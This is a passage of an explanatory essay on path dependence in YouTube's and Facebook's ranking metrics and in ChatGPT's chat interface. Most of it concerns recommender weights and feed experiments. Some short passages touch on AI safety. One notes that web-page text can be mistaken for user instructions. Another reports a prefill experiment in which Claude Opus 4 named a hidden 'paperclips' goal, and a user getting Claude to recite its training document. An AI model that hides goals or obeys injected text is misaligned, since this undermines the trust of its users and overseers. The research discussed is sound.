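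YouTube dealt with this problem separately from viewer ratings. Human evaluators judge videos against written guidelines, and a model extends their judgements to the whole site. YouTube then demotes videos the model classes as "borderline", or close to breaking its rules. Goodrow says the demotions, which began in 2019, led to a 70 percent drop in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

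In 2019, Bergen and Shaw also reported two newer internal measures. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to reward videos that did more than hold people's attention. It influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay as well as recommendations, although YouTube had not settled how it worked. The company would not say whether it had stopped using plain watch time.

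### Several goals in one score

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system in which one model predicts several kinds of behaviour. Clicks and time spent count as engagement, while likes, ratings and dismissals count as satisfaction. The system multiplies the predictions together into one score, and engineers set the weight of each by hand.

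Those weights can decide which video ranks first. In a simple version, where the score is predicted minutes multiplied by predicted satisfaction, the highlights get 0.102 × 0.9 = 0.092 and rank above the gossip, which gets 0.163 × 0.4 = 0.065. Halving the weight on satisfaction, by taking its square root, gives the highlights about 0.097 and the gossip 0.103. The gossip then ranks first again, although the company can still truthfully say that it includes satisfaction.

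In live tests, the best version of Zhao and colleagues' model raised the engagement measure by 0.45 percent and the survey-based satisfaction measure by 3.07 percent. Part of that came from the model's larger size, since an older design of the same size gained 0.1 and 1.89 percent. A better model can evidently improve both measures at once, at least by small amounts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers to argue that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. The paper by Zhao and colleagues cannot settle that question, because it does not give the weights for engagement and satisfaction.

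### Replaced or supplemented

YouTube now emphasizes viewer satisfaction when it describes its recommendations publicly. In 2021 Goodrow told Tubefilter that satisfaction was the most important thing for the recommender after responsibility. According to Search Engine Journal, Todd Beaupré, who works on recommendations at YouTube, said in 2025 that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. As of 2026, YouTube's help page for creators says the algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The page still lists how long people watch among the signals.

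Technical papers support part of that account. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), which Goodrow co-authored, describes adapting Google's Gemini language model to pick candidate videos. It reports live results as changes in engaged users, clicks, views and satisfaction, but gives no figure for total watch time. For long videos, people clicked on the new model's suggestions 1.42 times as often as on the old model's, but watched for 0.72 times as long per view. If every click counts as one view, the new model produced 1.42 × 0.72 ≈ 1.02 times as many minutes watched per impression. The two models were therefore almost equal on long videos by the 2016 measure, and YouTube put the new one into use.

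However, YouTube still uses watch time to evaluate changes to its recommendations. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a correction that stops YouTube's satisfaction scores from favouring creators a viewer already knows. In the launch tests, YouTube's engineers found that the effect on overall watch time was neutral to slightly positive, and took this as a sign that the change had not hurt short-term engagement.

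YouTube therefore kept watch time but added other measures. Watch time went from being the top goal to being one part of the score and a check on new designs. No one outside the company knows how much it still counts.

YouTube still uses watch time largely because of its present incentives. It earns most of its revenue from advertising, and more viewing gives it more advertisements to sell. A new video service with the same business would probably track watch time too. Past decisions explain more about the years from 2012 to 2016, when a company-wide target kept watch time as the measure while the recommender grew much stronger. Choosing watch time over clicks was sensible in 2012. But YouTube could have started using surveys sooner because they needed no new technology, even if predicting the responses of viewers who didn't answer required better models.

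### Evidence of harm

Critics say that YouTube's pursuit of watch time rewarded outrageous videos and led some viewers towards extremism. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on the recommender and left Google in 2013, feared that YouTube would not act until public anger became severe or its methods began to reduce watch time. Some cases of people becoming radicalised on YouTube have been documented, but they cannot show how common this is or whether the recommender caused it.

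Brookings' *Echo chambers rabbit holes and ideological bias* explains why outsiders struggle to measure how YouTube's recommender affects what people watch. Researchers can ask volunteers for their viewing histories, but then cannot tell which videos people watched because of the recommender and which they would have chosen anyway. They can also collect recommendations automatically, but an automated account lacks a real person's history. The study had real users follow YouTube's recommendations, and found that these led to a mild ideological echo chamber and seldom to extremist material. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand add in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* that valid results depend on many choices of method, each with its own trade-offs.

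In YouTube's defence, Goodrow cites independent research and says that people's viewing of political videos mostly reflects preferences they also show elsewhere online. He also reports that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. If that figure is right, some of the worst material also reduced watch time, but outsiders lack the data to check it. Because YouTube changes its recommender often, studies made after the 2019 demotions cannot show how recommendations affected viewers while the billion-hour target was in force.

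## Facebook: changing the weights that rank the feed

YouTube does not publish the weights it gives to clicks, minutes and satisfaction. Facebook also kept its weights private until 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to American regulators and Congress, and journalists reported their contents. The documents describe the News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open Facebook. In January 2018 the company, now called Meta, changed how it ranked those posts. Some of its researchers soon concluded that the new ranking rewarded anger, and people at Facebook spent the next few years arguing about which parts to undo.

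### Why Facebook changed the ranking

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the change on 11 January 2018. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reports that he told his product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and to help people have "more meaningful social interactions". Users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and said that passively watching videos was worse for their well-being than talking to each other.

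Facebook also had a commercial reason, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article based on the internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. Facebook's data scientists never fully worked out why, but the company feared that users would eventually leave.

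The engineers had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual, to predict how much more their authors would post. Respondents cared more about who responded to them than about how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The resulting formula counted a hostile comment the same as a friendly one.

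### Ranking two posts

Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. In early 2018 a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" was worth 5, as was a reshare without added text. A comment, message or reshare was worth 30 if Facebook considered it "significant", which for a comment meant about five words or more. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

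To rank a post, software had to predict these interactions before they happened. Suppose it makes the following predictions for two invented posts, each shown to 1,000 people:

| Interaction | Points each | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's angry post about immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 likes = 200 | 50 likes = 50 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 20 "love" = 100 | 60 "angry" = 300 |
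| Reshares without text | 5 | None | 50 reshares = 250 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 comments = 150 | 20 comments = 600 |
| Total | | 450 | 1,200 |
| After the relationship multiplier | | 450 × 1 = 450 | 1,200 × 0.3 = 360 |

The immigration post has far more points at first, but the multiplier for strangers puts the photo ahead, as Zuckerberg had promised. (The multiplier of 1 for friends is an assumption.)

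Facebook also gave posts credit for interactions further along a chain of reshares, a component it called "downstream MSI". If each of the 50 reshares leads to 4 more points from the sharer's friends, the immigration post gains 200 points, for a total of 560, and overtakes the photo, which nobody reshared. The real system used thousands of signals and calculated a separate score for each user, so this example shows only how the main parts combined.

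### How publishers and parties responded

The change did much of what Facebook wanted commercially. In tests in August 2018, comments fell more slowly and more people used Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that people spent less time on Facebook, but a 2019 research note cited by Metz lists time spent viewing the feed among the measures that rose. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. However, in surveys in summer 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

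That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook. One of his company's biggest successes was a list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacks on BuzzFeed or arguments about race. BuzzFeed struggled to find readers for its articles on animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

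BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the ranking. But Facebook's data supported part of his complaint. In November 2018 a company researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and then found the same pattern for 13 other publishers and websites.

Political parties also told Facebook that they had adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in India and Taiwan. These are the parties' own explanations, and campaigns can turn nasty for other reasons. But the incentive they describe resembles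 lock-in, because a party that softened its posts while its rivals did not would lose attention to them.

In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a Facebook spokesperson said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The company cited research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and said that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. But its researchers had made a narrower accusation, that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be more negative. That can be true even in a country that was already divided.

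### Which parts Facebook reversed

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that had been reshared so far that viewers neither knew nor followed the original author. Other staff later focused on downstream MSI, the part of the ranking formula that promoted posts expected to draw comments and shares as people reshared them. Early tests showed that reducing its weight for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

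Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to apply the change more widely. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to measure whether people were having worthwhile conversations, and Zuckerberg was now using it to decide whether to fix the harm it caused. Facebook did not say until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts.

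Removing the angry reaction's weight took nearly as long. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces its value from 5 points in 2017 to 4 in 2018, then to 1.5 and to zero in September 2020. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Zuckerberg had once suggested that users click "angry" to show they disliked something, although this made Facebook show them more of it.

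Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* disputes that Facebook set out to promote anger. When the company added five new emojis, its engineers had to give them some weight, and clicking one expressed a stronger feeling than a like. They gave "love" the same 5 points as "angry". That is a reasonable defence of the choice in 2017, but a weaker one for keeping those weights after the findings of 2019.

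Staff proposed lowering the value of the angry reaction in July 2019 and again later that year, but Facebook left it unchanged both times. The company was reluctant to treat one emotion as worth less than another. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that angry posts might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Staff thought changing the value would be much easier than the alternative of building software to recognise toxic comments. The limits of AI at the time therefore help explain why Facebook relied on counting clicks.

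When Facebook finally set the value to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active. At the same time, Facebook raised "love" to 2 points from 1.5, the value an earlier cut had given every reaction. With those values and everything else unchanged, the invented photo scores 390 and the immigration post scores 470, so the immigration post still ranks first. Also removing downstream MSI, which Zuckerberg resisted, would reduce the immigration post's score to 270, so in this example that reform matters more than the one Facebook adopted.

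Facebook could also lower the score of a post it considered harmful, but this did not always work. It demoted suspect posts by cutting their scores in half, and in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached as much as a billion, and half of that still put a post at the top of the feed.

### Experiments with chronological feeds

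The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this in collaboration with Meta during the 2020 American election. The study moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months and left the others on the usual ranking. People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both services. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they saw fewer insults and slurs. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Meta therefore stood to lose a lot of users' attention by switching to chronological feeds, and the study found little political benefit from doing so.

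A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why switching off a ranking algorithm may have so little effect on people's opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users in summer 2023 and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

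When people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm, they used X more and their views on current politics became more conservative. For example, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (12 percent against 8). People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not significantly change their views or the accounts they followed.

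The path dependence here comes from the accounts users follow. The algorithm introduces people to new accounts, they follow some of them, and those accounts continue to fill their feeds after the algorithm is off. A company therefore can't restore users' old feeds just by returning to its old ranking. Some of the difference could instead arise because people who had already chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who had kept the default. Switching off the algorithm reduced engagement only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance, so X may have less to lose than Meta from offering the choice.

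### Experiments with other rankings

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people want what engagement ranking gives them. In February 2023 the researchers collected the top ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users and the ten newest from accounts each user followed. The users rated the tweets without knowing which list each came from. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological list. Users very slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list.

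Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common. Ranking feeds by what people say they want would make them more pleasant but perhaps more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, whereas a company could search millions of posts for polite ones from the other side.

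Two other studies also found a gap between what people choose and what holds their attention. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that when young adults arranged a news feed for themselves, the result resembled the engagement-maximising order even less than a random order did. Unlike Milli and colleagues' lists, these feeds contained about as much material from across the political spectrum as the engagement ranking. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 percent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, and 29 percent preferred the baseline feed. Feeds that people set up through a structured form did barely better than the baseline, so a settings page may not be enough. People who prefer a feed in a study also may not return to it every day, and a company would need to know whether they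 do.

LLMs have made it possible to rank posts by their content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to find posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension moved those posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. The experiment lasted ten days, including three without any changes to the feed, and 1,256 people completed it. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though they could have missed a small one.

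*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this kind, which ran for six months around the 2024 election. For the test, 9,386 people installed an extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Each person kept the normal ranking or received one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added news from 95 credible sources.

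Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and use of X rose by 0.32. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, particularly those who received extra news. Ranking insults lower and compassionate posts higher reduced hostility without significantly worsening people's experience, so it looks like the better option for users.

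If a billion people each spent 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) less on Facebook a day, the company would lose about six million hours of attention daily. That would hurt a business that sells advertising, although probably much less than a chronological feed would. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues also could not test how publishers would respond if every user had the new ranking. Publishers and parties became more negative after 2018, so some might become less negative if Facebook rewarded different posts. The benefit would then be larger than the study measured.

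### Rules and lawsuits

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including Facebook, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed of accounts the user follows meets this requirement and lets people avoid engagement ranking. But the company can keep the profiled feed as the default, and it loses little if few users switch. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76 percent of the X users had been on the default feed.

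American lawsuits have challenged the services' design more directly. The plaintiffs object to features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, and endless scrolling, which removes the bottom of the page where a reader might have stopped. On 25 March 2026, the jury in the Los Angeles trial where YouTube's Goodrow had testified found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A New Mexico jury had decided against Meta the day before.

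In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, disputing the jury's conclusion that the company had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

In August, Meta agreed to pay a much larger sum, $17 billion, to settle with American states, which ended a federal trial in California before Zuckerberg could testify (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The amount is about a fifth of Facebook's 2020 revenue, though the company has grown considerably since. In October, a court began choosing a jury for another trial, of Meta and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over similar features (CBS News' *Jury selection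 begins in Meta and Snap trial*). These cases concern young people's mental health and don't establish whether the 2018 weights made politics angrier, but they make it more expensive to keep a design whose main purpose is to hold attention.

### Would Facebook choose engagement ranking again?

Facebook would very probably choose some form of engagement ranking if it started today. It sells attention to advertisers, and Guess and colleagues found that people spend much less time on its services without its ranking algorithm. Newer companies have made the same choice. In 2021, TikTok reportedly ranked videos by predicting how long people would watch and whether they would like or comment, although it had no existing News Feed to preserve. Present incentives therefore explain why Facebook uses some form of engagement ranking.

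They explain the particular weights much less well. Facebook chose the weights within weeks to stop a decline in commenting. By early 2019 its ranking team had concluded that optimising for meaningful social interactions (MSI) no longer increased how often people opened the app. Yet a year later Zuckerberg was still judging reforms by their effect on MSI, a target that a new company would not have had to defend.

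Facebook's handling of the angry reaction comes close to what Liebowitz and Margolis call a third-degree error. From 2019 the company had evidence of harm and a simple remedy, but it waited more than a year to apply the remedy. It learned that users would stay just as active only after making the change, though it could have found out earlier with the kind of test it ran routinely. The delay came from the company's caution and its attachment to a metric, since no outside developer or customer contract prevented the change.

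## ChatGPT: a text box that became the standard interface

OpenAI gave itself two weeks to get ChatGPT ready for the public, less than the month or so that Facebook's engineers had to set the weights for the News Feed. It released the chatbot on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, not a finished product. People now use much the same chat window to direct agents that work for hours. The format software uses to exchange messages with the model has also lasted, as has the helpful assistant character.

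### A launch that few people expected to matter

OpenAI nearly dropped the chatbot before releasing it. Willison (2025), a programmer who collected early accounts for ChatGPT's third anniversary, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as telling Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." In autumn 2022 OpenAI shelved the chatbot to work on tools for particular fields. It revived the chatbot in November, after those tools had failed to catch on among its own staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI.

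A small group of outsiders had already tried it. The researcher Liam Fedus recalled that about 10 percent of the group used it every day (The Verge, 2024). Two were company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this as a sign that the product might last, but expectations were low at the time. Employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison. It had a million users within five days.

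Managers had told staff not to call the release a product launch. An Atlantic article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* says chief executive Sam Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market and see how ordinary people would use the company's AI.

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's customers typed text into a test page or sent it through the API, and the model continued it. InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, could follow an instruction, but it treated each request separately. Someone who wanted a shorter version of an answer had to paste the answer into a new prompt, while in ChatGPT they could type "make it shorter".

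The change took little new technology. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, using slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI converted its older instruction data into dialogue. OpenAI illustrated the improvement with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

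### Why conversation suited a model that could not act

At launch, ChatGPT could only write text. It declined questions about current events because it had no internet access, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that week. A programmer could paste in faulty code and get a suggested fix, but then had to run the code and paste back any new error. The user took every action and saw each answer before it had any effect.

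This arrangement also made up for some of the model's weaknesses. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might fail a question and then answer it correctly after a slight rewording, and that it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. In a conversation, a wrong guess wastes perhaps a minute, because the user reads the reply and corrects it. An agent that guesses wrongly at the start of a long task may build hours of work on the mistake.

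### The chat window and long tasks

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to move her website to a new payment company. The job takes four hours, and the agent splits it among five helpers working in parallel. A chat window displays this badly. Its messages show what the agent did last, but not how much work remains. The helpers' reports arrive mixed together, so the owner can miss one helper's failure among routine updates from the others.

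The most time and work are lost when the agent needs the owner to make a decision. Twenty minutes into the job, the agent needs her to decide whether returning customers can keep their saved cards. If it asks in the chat while she is out for the afternoon, it does nothing for three hours and forty minutes until she returns. She may have to throw away most of the work if it guesses instead.

Companies have shipped several alternatives, usually beside the chat:

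- **A separate view of the work.** Anthropic's Artifacts (June 2024) and OpenAI's Canvas (October 2024) put a document or program in its own panel, where the user can see the current version without searching old messages.
- **Questions and plans before the start.** OpenAI's deep research tool (February 2025) asks about unclear points first, then lists its steps in a side panel. Jules, Google's coding agent, shows a plan for approval before it changes any code.
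- **A list of jobs.** OpenAI's Codex agent (May 2025) runs coding tasks separately and shows the state of each. Google's Antigravity (November 2025) has a screen for managing several agents at once.

All of these still take typed instructions through a text box, but the transcript is losing its role as the main display of the work. Companies can make this change easily because they can add a new panel without making anyone give up the old chat window.

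### Message roles and the programming interface

Software that uses a chat model has to tell it who said what. On 1 March 2023 OpenAI introduced Chat Completions, an interface in which a program sends a list of messages and labels each with a role. The "system" message contains the developer's instructions, such as "answer only questions about train times". "User" messages come from the customer, and "assistant" messages are the model's earlier replies. The model then writes the next assistant message.

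The model keeps no record between requests, so the program sends the whole conversation every time. The first request contains one message, the second three and the third five, so over *n* turns the program sends *n*² messages in total. That is 100 messages for a ten-turn chat, which hardly matters, but 90,000 for an agent that takes 300 steps, although the exchange has only 600. Storing processed text, as Amazon does for Alexa+, reduces repeated processing, but the format still suits short conversations better than long jobs.

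Tools did not fit the original roles either. In June 2023 OpenAI let the model request an action by naming a function in the developer's program and supplying its inputs. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the list of messages. An agent's work therefore takes the form of a conversation even when nobody is talking to it. Text from a web page also sits in the same list as the user's instructions, and a model may mistake one for the other.

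OpenAI has revised the interface several times:

| Interface | Introduced | What the developer's program sends | What OpenAI did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | June 2020 | One piece of text to continue | Labelled it legacy in July 2023 and withdrew its older models in January 2024 |
| Chat Completions | March 2023 | The full list of messages with roles | Kept it, but recommends Responses for new projects |
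| Assistants | November 2023 | New messages for a conversation that OpenAI stores | Announced in August 2025 that it would shut it down on 26 August 2026 |
| Responses | March 2025 | Messages, tool results and other items, with the option of letting OpenAI store them | Made it the main interface for agents |

Developers left the first interface quickly. By July 2023, four months after its introduction, Chat Completions accounted for 97 percent of the use of OpenAI's GPT models through its API. Both the format and the price attracted developers, as the model introduced with Chat Completions cost a tenth as much as its predecessor.

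Chat Completions has been harder to replace because rivals copied it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its API to accept the same requests, as do popular programs for running open models. Google and Anthropic added compatible versions alongside their own interfaces. A developer can often change supplier by editing the web address, the access key and the model's name. This makes OpenAI easier to leave while entrenching its format, much as a typist in the 1890s could change employers easily as long as the next office also had QWERTY machines.

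The fate of the Assistants interface supports this explanation. It was newer and could do more, but few outside products had copied it, and OpenAI could close it with a year's notice. OpenAI had also moved its main features into Responses, so developers had a replacement. A company designing an interface for agents today, with no existing code to accommodate, would probably start with something closer to Responses. It would still want to keep the useful part of the old roles, the separation of the developer's instructions from the user's.

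### The helpful assistant

The assistant character in these messages is older than ChatGPT. Askell, Bai and colleagues described an early version at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted to study how to make a general AI system "helpful, honest, and harmless" while models were still limited, and to use the results as a baseline for work on stronger ones.

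An LLM without further training only continues text, so the researchers gave it a script to continue. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and an obliging AI, about 4,600 words long in total, and put a real user's question at the end. This made another obliging answer the most likely continuation. When the model began to write the label for the human's next turn, the software stopped it and waited for the user.

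Two of the researchers had written the script ad hoc, before they had any tests for it. None of its conversations showed the AI refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, apparently because they inferred this from the AI's character in the script. Askell and colleagues also saw that the method was limited, because a model could imitate an honest expert without being honest about itself, for instance by implying that it could book a flight.

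The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the void* (2025) that this sketch left most of the character undefined. In 2021 there were no real assistants to imitate, so a model had to fill the gaps from science fiction and other writing about AI. Later models could also learn from the many ChatGPT conversations people posted online. In a comment on the post, nostalgebraist writes that most of the noticeable traits of today's assistants were either chosen by people early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", or invented by models to complete the description.

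Some evidence suggests that such habits spread. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that ChatGPT too often repeated that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Whether V3 picked this up from web pages or DeepSeek trained it on ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's early product had affected another company's model.

The replies to the essay concern how much of this survives later training. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that public discussion of dangerous AI does much to make models dangerous. He accepted that such text affects a model at first, but argued that the effect gets "massively swamped by post-training", the stage in which a company trains the model to behave as the company wants. If a model could adopt either a good or a bad character, stories about bad AI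 might shift the odds a little, but post-training would shift them far more towards whichever character it rewards.

Another participant answered that many different characters could behave identically during training. A kind model and one that only follows the rules may give the same answers to every training question but differ on a new one. If the post-training examples do not distinguish the two, the older text may still determine which one the model becomes. Others in *the void*'s comment section disagreed about what causes flattery. One blamed training on human ratings, and another cited studies that found flattery in models before such training.

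Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, take a position between these in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that an LLM first learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Claude, for example, has explained the human taste for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". When the researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding its secret goal, it completed the sentence by naming the goal as making paperclips, a common example in writing about AI disasters. They consider it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training encouraged that goal, so the model must have picked it up from its pretraining data. They are unsure how completely their account explains what assistants do.

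Their examples show that old text influences the character, a broader claim than nostalgebraist's about the 2021 sketch. The idea also predates Anthropic's paper. By 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-2, were writing scenes in which a person talks to a friendly and very helpful AI. Participants in the debate suggested turning a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT into an assistant with modern methods, to test directly whether it develops the same traits.

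Anthropic has since written a much fuller character. In 2026 it published the "constitution" it uses in training Claude, which is more than 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison (2026). At roughly 26,000 words, it is between five and six times the length of the 2021 script. Amanda Askell, the first author of the earlier paper, had already confirmed that the document existed after a user got Claude to recite parts of it. A company can rewrite the character without asking outside developers to change any code, though users who liked the old one may object. Any company that sells help would want its product to be helpful, so the early sketch is more likely to explain odd details, such as how an assistant talks about being an AI, than helpfulness itself.

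### What the chat logs show about early habits

Users' habits are harder for a company to change. In a study published in May 2026, Zhu and colleagues analyzed about 140,000 chats and found that people soon settle on a few phrasings. The chats came from a research website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations.

The researchers looked at the first message of each chat and separated the task from the wording around it. In "Please write a poem about rain", the task is the poem and "please" belongs to the wording. They used a language model to turn each wording into a list of numbers, so that similar wordings had similar lists, and measured the distance between the lists. They did most of this analysis on 2,032 regular users, each with at least ten chats spread over 15 days or more.

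The number of different tasks rose steadily with use, but the number of different wordings almost stopped growing. Their fitted formulas, for a user's *i*-th chat, are:

- tasks ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898
- wordings ≈ 1.004 × ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

After five chats, the average user had tried about four kinds of task and two kinds of wording. After twenty, they had tried about 14 kinds of task and 3.5 kinds of wording. Users did not converge on one best style, since each user's wordings stayed more similar to each other than to other users' wordings.

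People often reused words from their first five chats. Those who had said "please" in those chats used it in 29 percent of their later ones, against 2.5 percent for everyone else, a ratio of about 11.5. For the greeting "hi", the ratio was 49. For comparison, the researchers did the same calculation for the letter "b", which is unrelated to style, and got 2.2.

Some people are more polite than others and would say "please" in both their first chat and their fiftieth. Zhu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between users, and the link remained strong. But each person either used a word early or did not, so the model still relies on comparisons between different people and cannot fully separate habits they formed on the site from habits they brought with them. The researchers also identified users by internet address, which can count several members of a household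 as one user.

Evidence that users later changed their wording comes from 246 people who used both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their last few GPT-3.5 chats were nearly identical in wording, but their first GPT-4 chats differed from those about as much as a beginner's chats differ from each other. These people had chosen to try a new model, so they may have been unusually curious. Still, they changed their wording even though both models had the same chat window.

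Users who varied the wording of their early prompts more also tended to use the site for longer. Each 0.01 increase in the average distance between a user's first few prompts was associated with about 5 percent more days on the site. Experimenting may have helped people find uses for the chatbot, or keen users may have experimented more.

### The case that chat is simply good

On launch day, Altman argued that one language interface could serve every kind of request. Anyone who can write a message to a colleague can use a chatbot without learning any menus, and the same box accepts a tax question, a poem or a faulty program. Once the model can handle a new kind of task, the company can support it in the box at no extra cost.

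OpenAI's own history is good evidence for this view. In 2022 it had no chat users to protect, and it preferred specialised tools until it found that its staff didn't take to them. So OpenAI chose chat over an alternative at least once before anybody depended on it. The later chatbots from Google and Microsoft, and the chat app that Apple gave the new Siri, are weaker evidence because ChatGPT had already shaped what the public expected by the time they were released.

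The drawback is that an empty text box does not show what the system can do. A menu lists its commands, and old voice assistants at least reported an error when they didn't recognise one, but a chatbot gives some answer to almost anything. Zhu and colleagues suggest that someone who gets a mediocre summary may conclude that AI can't do better, when a different request would have produced a good one. They recommend showing new users several ways of asking and offering controls other than text for some tasks.

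A company starting today would very probably still choose a text box for questions and short requests. It would have less reason to use a column of messages as the main display for a job that runs overnight, and the companies with the most chat users are already building task lists and approval screens for such jobs.

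## Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI: users attached to a chatbot's behaviour

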